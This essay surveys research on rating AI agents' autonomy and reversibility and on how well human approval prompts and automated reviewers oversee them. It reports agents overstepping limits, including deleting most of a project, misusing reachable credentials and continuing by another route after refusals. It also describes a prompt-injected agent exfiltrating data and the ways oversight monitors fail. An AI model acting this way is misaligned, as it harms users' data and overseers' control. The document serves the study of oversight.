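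Another approach is to measure an agent's influence rather than look at its tool list. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates how much an agent's actions reveal about the later state of its environment. If the environment ends up the same whatever the agent does, the agent's empowerment is zero. In one test, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a simulated shop's website and log in. Typing valid credentials scored an average of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones (an approximation in the method allows negative scores). The method identified logging in as a pivotal action without anyone having listed it beforehand.

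Empowerment depends on what an agent actually does, however, so Agent A's credential would add little to its score on days when Agent A did not use it. Incompetence can also raise the score. In a customer-service test, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented invalid tool calls that produced a variety of error messages.

### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score an agent by reading the code that controls its model, without running the agent. They tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework in which many of a developer's choices appear as settings in the code.

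They first divide autonomy into impact and oversight. Impact covers the actions an agent can take and the environment it runs in. Oversight covers how the agents in a system interact (orchestration), whether the system consults a person, and how well people can see what it is doing (observability).

Reviewers next match each attribute to something in the code. For actions, they check whether the developer has switched off code execution. For the environment, they check whether code runs in a container that protects the host machine. For human input, they check whether the agent is set to ask at every step, only when it is about to finish, or never. Each attribute then gets a low, middle or high score for autonomy.

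Three researchers scored ten applications and then agreed on consensus results. The last column shows how closely they agreed before reaching consensus, measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications scoring low / middle / high | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Any action that code can perform | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 |
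| Environment | Container with further limits | Internet and host machine | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed in advance | No limit on interactions | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults | Never consults | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 |

Two of the applications, GPT-Academic and AutoTx, differ in much the same way as Agents A and B. GPT-Academic scored high for actions and environment but always consults its user, while AutoTx scored in the middle for both and never consults its user. GPT-Academic therefore ranks higher on impact, and AutoTx on independence from its user.

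Most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, but Composio consistently overrode the default and ran code outside the protective container. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a framework's defaults can influence how responsibly people build on it.

Agreement was weakest on actions, the attribute that matters most for measuring an action space. Developers can write their own tools or bring in other frameworks, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an application can do.

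The method is cheap and safe because nobody runs the agent, and it can identify risks before deployment. But it therefore misses behavior that emerges only in use, and it can't show how users respond. An agent set to ask at every step may continue without a person's answer if the developer has set up an automatic reply after a delay. Even a protected container can reach the internet by default, and the code may not show what an outside service would let the agent do.

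Feng and colleagues object that code inspection misses how the user and agent interact. They prefer user-assisted tests, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. A user then gives more help in each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate, and the help it needed determines its autonomy level. These tests capture more of the interaction but can take five rounds. They also measure how much help an agent needs to succeed, which may differ from how often the finished product asks for help.

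### A profile with four dimensions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes each agent with four scores instead of two, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. Goal complexity is how well an agent can break down and balance difficult goals, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

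| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, though AlphaGo can only place stones on a simulated board and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can operate a computer.

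The efficacy score combines the size of an agent's impact with the type of environment it acts in. In a simulated environment, the agent's effects stay inside the simulation. In a mediated one, they reach the world only through people, and in a physical one, the agent acts on objects directly. An agent scores 3 if it has minor impact in a physical environment, intermediate impact in a mediated one, or comprehensive control of a simulated one.

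A live database doesn't fit any of these environments well, because it isn't a physical object but an agent can change it without a human intermediary. Agent A scores 3 if it has intermediate impact in a mediated environment. Agent B also scores 3, because it has comprehensive control of an environment that its owner can reset. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as rough guidance and suggest that reversibility could be another dimension, which would separate the two agents.

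### Why a tool list understates an agent's reach

All these measures depend on knowing what an agent can do, and a list of its official tools usually doesn't cover everything. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's "effective authority" as every operation it can bring about, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes how cloud-hosted agents inherit "ambient authority", such as keys and tokens left in the environment where they run. In the PocketOS incident, an agent misused a credential it could reach.

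An agent can also accumulate permissions that nobody meant to grant. According to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent that logs in to an MCP server gets access to every tool on it, with no separate check for each one.

A shell, which lets an agent run almost any command on a computer, makes a tool list even less informative. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) inventoried one coding agent and found that only 30% of its tools were visible at the start of a session. For each of ten effects the agent could have, Takashita then removed every tool named for that effect, and five of the ten were still possible through the shell. The study covers only one agent, but any agent with a shell could have the same gap.

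Chained calls extend an agent's reach further. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that, in a single workflow, writes a file, runs a command, and updates a repository, triggering changes in a cloud service. A reviewer who rated the file-writing tool on its own could easily class it as reversible.

Safin and Balta's definition of agency would miss part of this reach, because it counts a tool only if the tool expands what the agent can accomplish for the task at hand. Agent A's work may never require it to delete a database, so on a strict reading the credential adds nothing to its agency, even though it is the most dangerous thing Agent A has. A score meant to measure risk has to include what the agent could do by mistake or on an attacker's instructions.

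### The need for a single ranking

A regulator who must write one rule, or a manager who must set one limit, can't do much with a profile until someone combines its scales. If one agent scores at least as high as another on every scale, they can rank the two without weighting the scales. They can't rank Agents A and B this way, because each scores higher on one scale.

If a company averages Safin and Balta's two levels, with a weight of w on autonomy and 1 − w on agency, Agent A scores 5 − w and Agent B scores 2 + 3w. Agent B ranks higher only if autonomy gets more than three-quarters of the weight. Averaging the levels is itself doubtful, because nothing shows that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 4 to level 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also leave open how to weight environments.

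Companies can avoid averaging by using the scores to sort tasks. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, did this for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into a tier that the agent handles without an engineer, with audits every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

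Because the tier determines the amount of supervision, Dayos gets one ranking without a general autonomy score. Sorting requests into tiers still requires judgment. The first tier includes requests for access to systems, which Dayos treats as fully reversible. An administrator can revoke access granted to the wrong person, but that person will still know anything they read before the next audit.

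### How much of the dispute is verbal

People who favor reversibility have a different reply. They argue that an agent is less free if it can do only what others can undo. An employee who may draft any contract but sign none has little independence, even if nobody reads the drafts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that philosophers sometimes connect autonomy with the range of actions open to an agent, so this use of the word is legitimate. Feng and colleagues' use is also legitimate, and under it the employee has plenty of autonomy but little agency.

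The argument over which agent is "more autonomous" is therefore mostly about what the term means. Both sides can agree that Agent B works for longer without a person and that Agent A can do more lasting damage, and they expect the same things to happen. Stein has used both definitions. In the 2025 study with Cihon, Stein counted an agent's possible actions as part of its autonomy, but in the 2026 study, Stein treats the action space as separate and says that tools don't determine autonomy.

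The remaining practical disagreement is about which number should trigger more supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend stronger oversight for agents with more independence, but also stricter safety measures for agents with greater efficacy. A rule based only on independence would direct extra supervision to Agent B, whose mistakes damage a copy, while a rule based on irreversible reach would direct it to Agent A.

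The second rule is better, because an autonomy score mainly describes the supervision an agent already gets. If Agent B's owner adds prompts, the agent's autonomy level falls, but the damage it could do before anyone intervened stays the same. An owner can comply with an autonomy limit by adding supervision, just as a driver complies with a speed limit by slowing down, but somebody still has to set the limit, and a sensible choice depends on what the agent can do. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that work this way. Each would name the highest level of autonomy allowed for an agent with particular tools in a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew it if the agent gained a tool that can alter a database.

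Autonomy still affects risk. IMDA lists it among the factors that make an error more likely, and reversibility among those that determine how bad it would be. A company must consider both to estimate expected harm.

Companies can apply the second rule to single calls as well as to whole agents. Agent A's user now answers 80 prompts a day, and the one irreversible call may not be among them. If someone could identify that call in advance, the user might need to read only one prompt a day and could read it carefully.

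## Does frequent intervention show that oversight is working?

Agent A's user answers 80 approval prompts a day. People who measure autonomy by how often humans intervene would take this as a sign of close supervision. People who care more about whether actions can be undone may doubt that the user is still reading by the eightieth prompt. If the user answers many prompts without reading them, the number of answers is a poor measure of supervision.

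### What usage records show

The fullest account of how people supervise agents is the usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026. It draws on data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which customers use to connect their own software to its models. The API serves thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't link their requests into sessions, so the researchers analyzed a random sample of 998,481 separate tool calls. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, but this covers only one product, which people use mostly for programming. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it and checked its labels against internal data where they could.

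The study measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell slightly as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it as well as better models.

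The study's other main results compare two groups of users, periods or tasks.

| Measure | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
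| API tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

The first two rows show that experienced users approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt more often. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise. Beginners check each step beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. If this is right, a drop in approvals does not mean that people have stopped watching the agent.

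Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Their turns may be longer too, which gives them more time to interrupt. If their turns were 1.8 times as long, the rise from 5% to 9% of turns interrupted would mean no increase in interruptions per hour. The most experienced users are also unusual, because the comparison covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

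Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell over the same months that Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which suggests the fall is good news. However, the success rate covers only the hardest category of task, while the number of interventions is an average over all sessions. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and a successful task can still include a harmful action that nobody noticed.

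In the API data, human involvement falls as tasks become more complex, which is also where mistakes are likely to be harder to spot. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks as having a human involved, and 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Anthropic found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but sometimes made the opposite mistake, for example when an agent was merely processing a message that a person had written. At least 13% of calls on the simplest tasks, and at least 33% on complex ones, therefore had no person visibly involved. A customer might still review the results later, in a system that Anthropic can't see.

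Of the sampled calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The study's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible depends on how well a model can judge reversibility from a single call. Claude also scored each call for risk and for independence from human instructions. Few groups of similar calls scored high on both, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and agents that make long sequences of calls count for more in it than agents that finish in a few.

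Agents also prompt some interventions themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches 35% of the time and needed credentials or access 12% of the time. Each answer counts as a human intervention, so a developer who trains an agent to ask more questions will raise the intervention rate without making any user more watchful.

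Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes, because it expects this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It recommends focusing instead on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and step in. The company sells agents and benefits from rules that allow fewer approval prompts, so its advice needs evidence about what those prompts achieve.

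### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in the company's earlier account. We can't tell a careful reviewer from a careless one by a high approval rate alone. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. A careful user who refuses those 10 and 20 harmless ones approves 97%, the same as a user who refuses 30 at random and on average stops fewer than one dangerous command.

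Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, a higher rate than for shell commands. This may be partly because plans are easier to understand and come up less often. But people may also reject a sensible plan because they prefer another approach, while personal preference seldom affects whether to run a test.

Anthropic also measured how well people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

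The automated reviewer stopped 137 of the 143 commands that people stopped, plus 800 that people let through. Another 110 got past both. Adding human review to automated review would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

These results come from Anthropic, which was promoting the automated reviewer that outperformed the testers. The testers were working on unfamiliar code and had nothing at stake, which may have made them careless. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, and the testers who saw 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw fewer. An earlier version of the automated reviewer did somewhat worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to it was arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews every action carefully, but the experiment suggests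 that few people do. Even if users guarding their own code caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss about 59% of them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

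Many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports in the same article that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. People use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week, according to a separate Anthropic report on about 400,000 sessions, so even occasional prompts can mean many interruptions.

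Practitioners' own accounts are consistent with much of this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar. Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, read nothing and shipped the result after a test passed.

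The same survey shows that attention declines unevenly. Among respondents, 76.6% said they check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. On a more general question about oversight, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and many may have strong views on permissions, so the true level of care is probably lower.

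Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a preference. A user who has clicked "allow" 50 times may trust the action, or may be tired or in a hurry. A product that stops asking for approval because of those clicks could turn a tired user's habit into a permanent rule.

### What goes wrong when review fails

To find the causes of actual damage, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access between February 2024 and March 2026, covering 13 products. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

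Failures of user review contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action (some reports involved both). For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. Even a more attentive user might have approved the action when the prompt said so little. Errors by the model contributed to 168 reports and failures of the harness to 218, so poor review was seldom the only cause.

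The reports also show why users turn protection off. Some products run commands in a sandbox and, when a command fails, ask the user to let them rerun it outside the sandbox. After enough of these requests, users disable the sandbox. One user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Of the cases where the reports say whether the damage could be repaired, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. Of the users whose awareness is known, 83% noticed immediately, but many of them were still too late to prevent the harm, as can happen when a user sees a folder disappear and has no way to get it back.

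Public reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions used it. It contributed to 28% of the reported incidents, which is close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without permission checks. The two figures cover different products and periods, but their closeness is a reason not to conclude that automatic approval caused the damage just because it appears in so many reports. Users may have manually approved the actions behind much of the remaining damage.

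### A model of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs out, asking about fewer actions might prevent more harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulated reviewer who works perfectly up to a capacity of C prompts and then tires. The chance that the reviewer correctly judges a prompt after ℓ prompts is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, reliability is 100% up to the 25th prompt, then falls to 90% at the 30th, 60% at the 45th, and a minimum of 20% from the 65th onward. If Agent A's user followed this pattern, they would have a 30% chance of stopping a dangerous command at the 60th prompt. Averaged over all 80 prompts, the chance would be about 65%.

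Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases. A guard combining fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. It escalated actions above a threshold to the reviewer and let the others run. A dangerous action could get through because the guard didn't escalate it or because the tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold means the guard misses fewer dangerous actions, but the reviewer mistakenly approves more.

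| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse at every capacity. An extra prompt about a harmless action prevents nothing and leaves the reviewer more tired for the next dangerous one. Turan also ran a separate calculation that ignored fatigue and weighted a missed catastrophe 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. The best policy in that calculation was to escalate almost everything, so the case for fewer prompts depends on reviewer fatigue.

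Turan assumed this fatigue in simulated reviewers and did not measure it in human ones. Turan says explicitly that the result follows from assuming that reviewers become less reliable as prompts accumulate. The formula also doesn't let reviewers recover, for example after a break.

Results from Anthropic's testers give some support for the downward slope but none for the levels. Even early in a session, the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, below the 20% minimum for Turan's reviewer. The best shares of 64% to 72% are no guide to real products either, because 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. Most actions in ordinary work are harmless, so the best share there would probably be much lower.

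The model also needs an agreed list of dangerous actions. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The three agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Two attentive people could likewise refuse very different numbers of prompts from the same agent.

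### Clearer prompts and standing rules

Fatigue can't explain every bad approval, because people also make them in short sessions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless when seen without their history. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

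Each of the study's 80 volunteers used one of four interfaces to answer 12 prompts, half of them unsafe, so the number of prompts was not randomized. The conventional prompt gave a short description. The second added the exact details of the tool call, and the third added the user's original instructions and a complete log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked them to a statement of the consequence, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The last column below is calculated from the study's counts.

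| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time | Share of refusals that stopped an unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 84% |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 85% |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 84% |
| Statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 84% |

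The four interfaces would score the same on a count of interventions, but people using the conventional prompt approved more than twice as many unsafe requests as those who saw the consequence. Most of the improvement came from providing more information. The further gain from organizing that information is uncertain. After adjustment, the difference between the last two interfaces was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. In the hardest cases, where the violation depended on several earlier steps, participants still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two interfaces.

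Better review also takes longer. At the study's median times, reviewing Agent A's 80 daily prompts would take about 22 minutes with the conventional prompt and 44 minutes with the consequence view. Fatigue might reduce the benefit over a full day, but a session of 12 decisions is probably too short to show this.

Another way to reduce the burden is to let users set rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed every action themselves. A second group had an automated reviewer that handled 8 routine actions and referred the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that overstepped.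 A third group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they also reduced protection. People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those using the automated reviewer blocked 53.9%, and those using their own rules blocked 39.6%. After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything. The difference between the rules group and the automated reviewer group was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

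Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Participants felt in control in all three groups, so their sense of control did not indicate how much they blocked.

These results suggest that fewer prompts do not automatically mean better review. The group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach, and people with the automated reviewer approved 46% of the overreaching requests even though the reviewer had removed most of the routine ones. However, eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The study simulated a single day with no real money or data at stake, and Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment. The study still suggests that requiring approval for every action can help inexperienced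 users over a short session, which counts against treating Anthropic's advice as a general rule.

### The ironies of automation

Moving from approval to monitoring avoids the prompts but creates a problem already known from industrial automation. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered operators of chemical plants and similar processes who were left to watch for faults after their employers automated the routine work. Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm should therefore watch for rare faults, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails.

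Employers tried to keep operators alert by requiring them to log readings. Bainbridge observed that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An approval log has the same weakness, because it shows that someone clicked a button but not whether they understood the command.

Taking over is also difficult for someone who has only been watching. Skills fade without practice, and an operator who steps in lacks the detailed knowledge of the process that comes from running it. Manual operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that knowledge. A fault usually requires unusual actions, so the person taking over needs more skill than average despite having had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

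For an AI agent, this means that as interventions become rarer, they can also become less effective. A programmer who corrects an agent several times an hour knows the code and what the agent is doing to it. If the agent improves until it needs correcting only once a month, that programmer may have to diagnose a serious fault in code they have never read. The analogy isn't exact, since a programmer can often pause an agent and spend an hour reading, while a chemical reaction continues. That extra time helps most when the agent hasn't already done something that can't be undone.

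Later research supports the concern about reliable systems. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) describes complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than one should, which leads to failures. Researchers have found it in both experts and novices, and it is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment the paper cites, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still did worse than people doing the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) adds that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, which reassessed Bainbridge's paper after three decades, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

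Today's agents fail far more often than once in 10 million hours, so their users get more reminders to pay attention. If complacency follows the pattern in aviation and process control, it will get worse as agents improve.

### Which intervention statistics survive

Defenders of intervention measures can accept all this and reply that the problem is counting approvals. A person has to make a deliberate decision to refuse or interrupt an action, but may approve one just to dismiss the prompt. Hossain and colleagues' results support this reply. With each of the four interfaces, 84% or 85% of refusals stopped an unsafe request. But 37.5% of approved requests were unsafe with the conventional prompt, compared with 22% with the consequence view.

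Those percentages depend on half of the requests being unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe and people refused each kind of request at the same rate as before, only about 5% of refusals would stop an unsafe request. Interruptions are ambiguous too. Anthropic found that users often interrupt because the agent is slow or because they already have what they need. A refusal or an interruption is good evidence that someone was paying attention, but weaker evidence that the agent was doing harm.

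Refusing an agent's request doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the original refusal. A record of refusals is more useful if it also shows what the agent did next, and if users can say whether they are ruling out one command or the whole approach.

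Agent A's two refusals, like Agent B's single interruption, can't show how many dangerous actions got through. If both refusals stopped dangerous commands, and the user catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, about 13 others went ahead.

The missing statistic is the catch rate, the share of known dangerous commands that a reviewer stops. A company can measure it as Anthropic did, by occasionally replacing the text of a prompt with a dangerous command and ensuring that nothing runs if the reviewer approves. The company should compare catch rates for early and late prompts. It should also count refusals of harmless commands, since a reviewer who refuses everything would have a perfect catch rate.

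Some ordinary usage statistics are still useful. The longest unattended runs show how long an error might go unseen, whether or not users read the approval prompts. The share of calls with no human involvement is useful because people can't catch what they never see, and Anthropic's classification errors, if anything, make the reported share too low. Interruptions per hour, recorded with their reasons, can show whether anyone is watching between prompts. Total interventions per session are much harder to interpret, because they combine corrections with answers to the agent's questions and, in many products, routine approvals. The approval rate is the least informative, although it is among the easiest to collect.

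Users who keep finding planted commands may come to assume that a real danger is another test. Bainbridge similarly warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company would therefore have to plant commands rarely and tell users afterward. With few tests per person, it could learn the catch rate of a large group fairly quickly but would need months to learn one person's.

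## Can reversibility be judged before an agent acts?

Reversibility can guide supervision only if someone can rate an action before the agent takes it. Zhai and colleagues are confident this is possible, since they treat the reversibility ratio as a structural property of a task, known before the agent starts. Control theory gives a reason to doubt this, because recovery depends on the system's state and who is in control, as well as on the action. Tests published in autumn 2026 suggest that raters agree fairly well on extreme cases and poorly on those in between.

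### Five classes and three conditions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes for calls that agents make through MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. Software assigns each call a class before the call runs, and each class has a suggested policy.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
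| R1: restorable | The exact earlier state can come back | Act, then notify |
| R2: compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make it good | Never act without approval |

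An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the actor already has the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. If an audit log records every edit to a customer's account but only an administrator can change the account back, an edit falls into R3. A public post is R4 even if the agent can delete it, because people may already have read it.

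Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) make a similar distinction in their own labels in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. They class sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though sending it only adds a message to the mailbox.

Disclosure is harder to rate when it is a side effect. Suppose an agent moves a meeting and the calendar automatically notifies the guests. The agent can move the meeting back, but the guests have seen the change. Waghmare and Sufi's current rule is to ignore incidental notifications and rate only the calendar entry. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification would choose a higher class, and that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

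The class can also depend on the details of a call. A tool that runs database commands gets the class of the worst thing it can do, but a rule may lower the class for a narrowly defined type of call, such as a simple read-only query. A call that the software doesn't recognize counts as R4.

Waghmare and Sufi published a registry of draft ratings for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It places 62.1% of the tools in R0, 21.5% in R4, and the other 88 tools in the three classes between them. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are R4. The R4 shares are much higher than the 0.8% of calls that Anthropic judged irreversible, partly because they are shares of tools rather than calls.

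### How well raters agree

To check the registry, Sufi reviewed 150 of its tools, including every tool in R1 and R2 and roughly equal numbers from the other classes. Sufi left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
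| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The two sets of ratings agree on 85% of the tools in R0 and R4 but only 21% of those in the three middle classes. These middle classes make up a much larger share of the sample than of the registry, so the overall agreement of 51% understates agreement across the registry. Weighting each class by its size in the registry gives about 74%.

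Most of that higher figure comes from tools that only read, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Class R1 would let an agent change things without asking first, but Sufi moved 30 of the 31 tools in that class into classes for which the software asks a person by default. If those ratings are right, almost none of the tools in the registry would justify letting an agent make changes without asking.

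These ratings may not be right. Sufi is a coauthor of the paper and, for 139 of the 148 tools, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. AI also helped produce the registry, so the two sets of ratings may share some mistakes. At least one proposal was wrong, because the AI suggested R0 for a browser search tool and missed an option that writes the results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi planned a study with three people but did not carry it out, and they say that the match rate neither measures accuracy nor discredits the classes. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who would carry out the recovery, so two careful people could rate the same tool differently if they had different workplaces in mind.

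Raters agree more when asked a simpler question. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked only whether a tool is destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two AI models from different companies independently rated 366 tools and agreed on 89%. Two people then rated 60 of the tools without seeing the AI labels and settled each answer by discussion. Their answer matched the AI label for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In the other five cases, the AI label erred on the side of caution, marking a tool "destructive" when the people considered its action reversible or harmless.

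These raters could read each tool's source code. A cruder method that looked for telltale verbs, labels, confirmation steps and descriptions missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 code repositories that Yao and colleagues listed in full. A tool's name and description are evidently a poor guide to what its code does.

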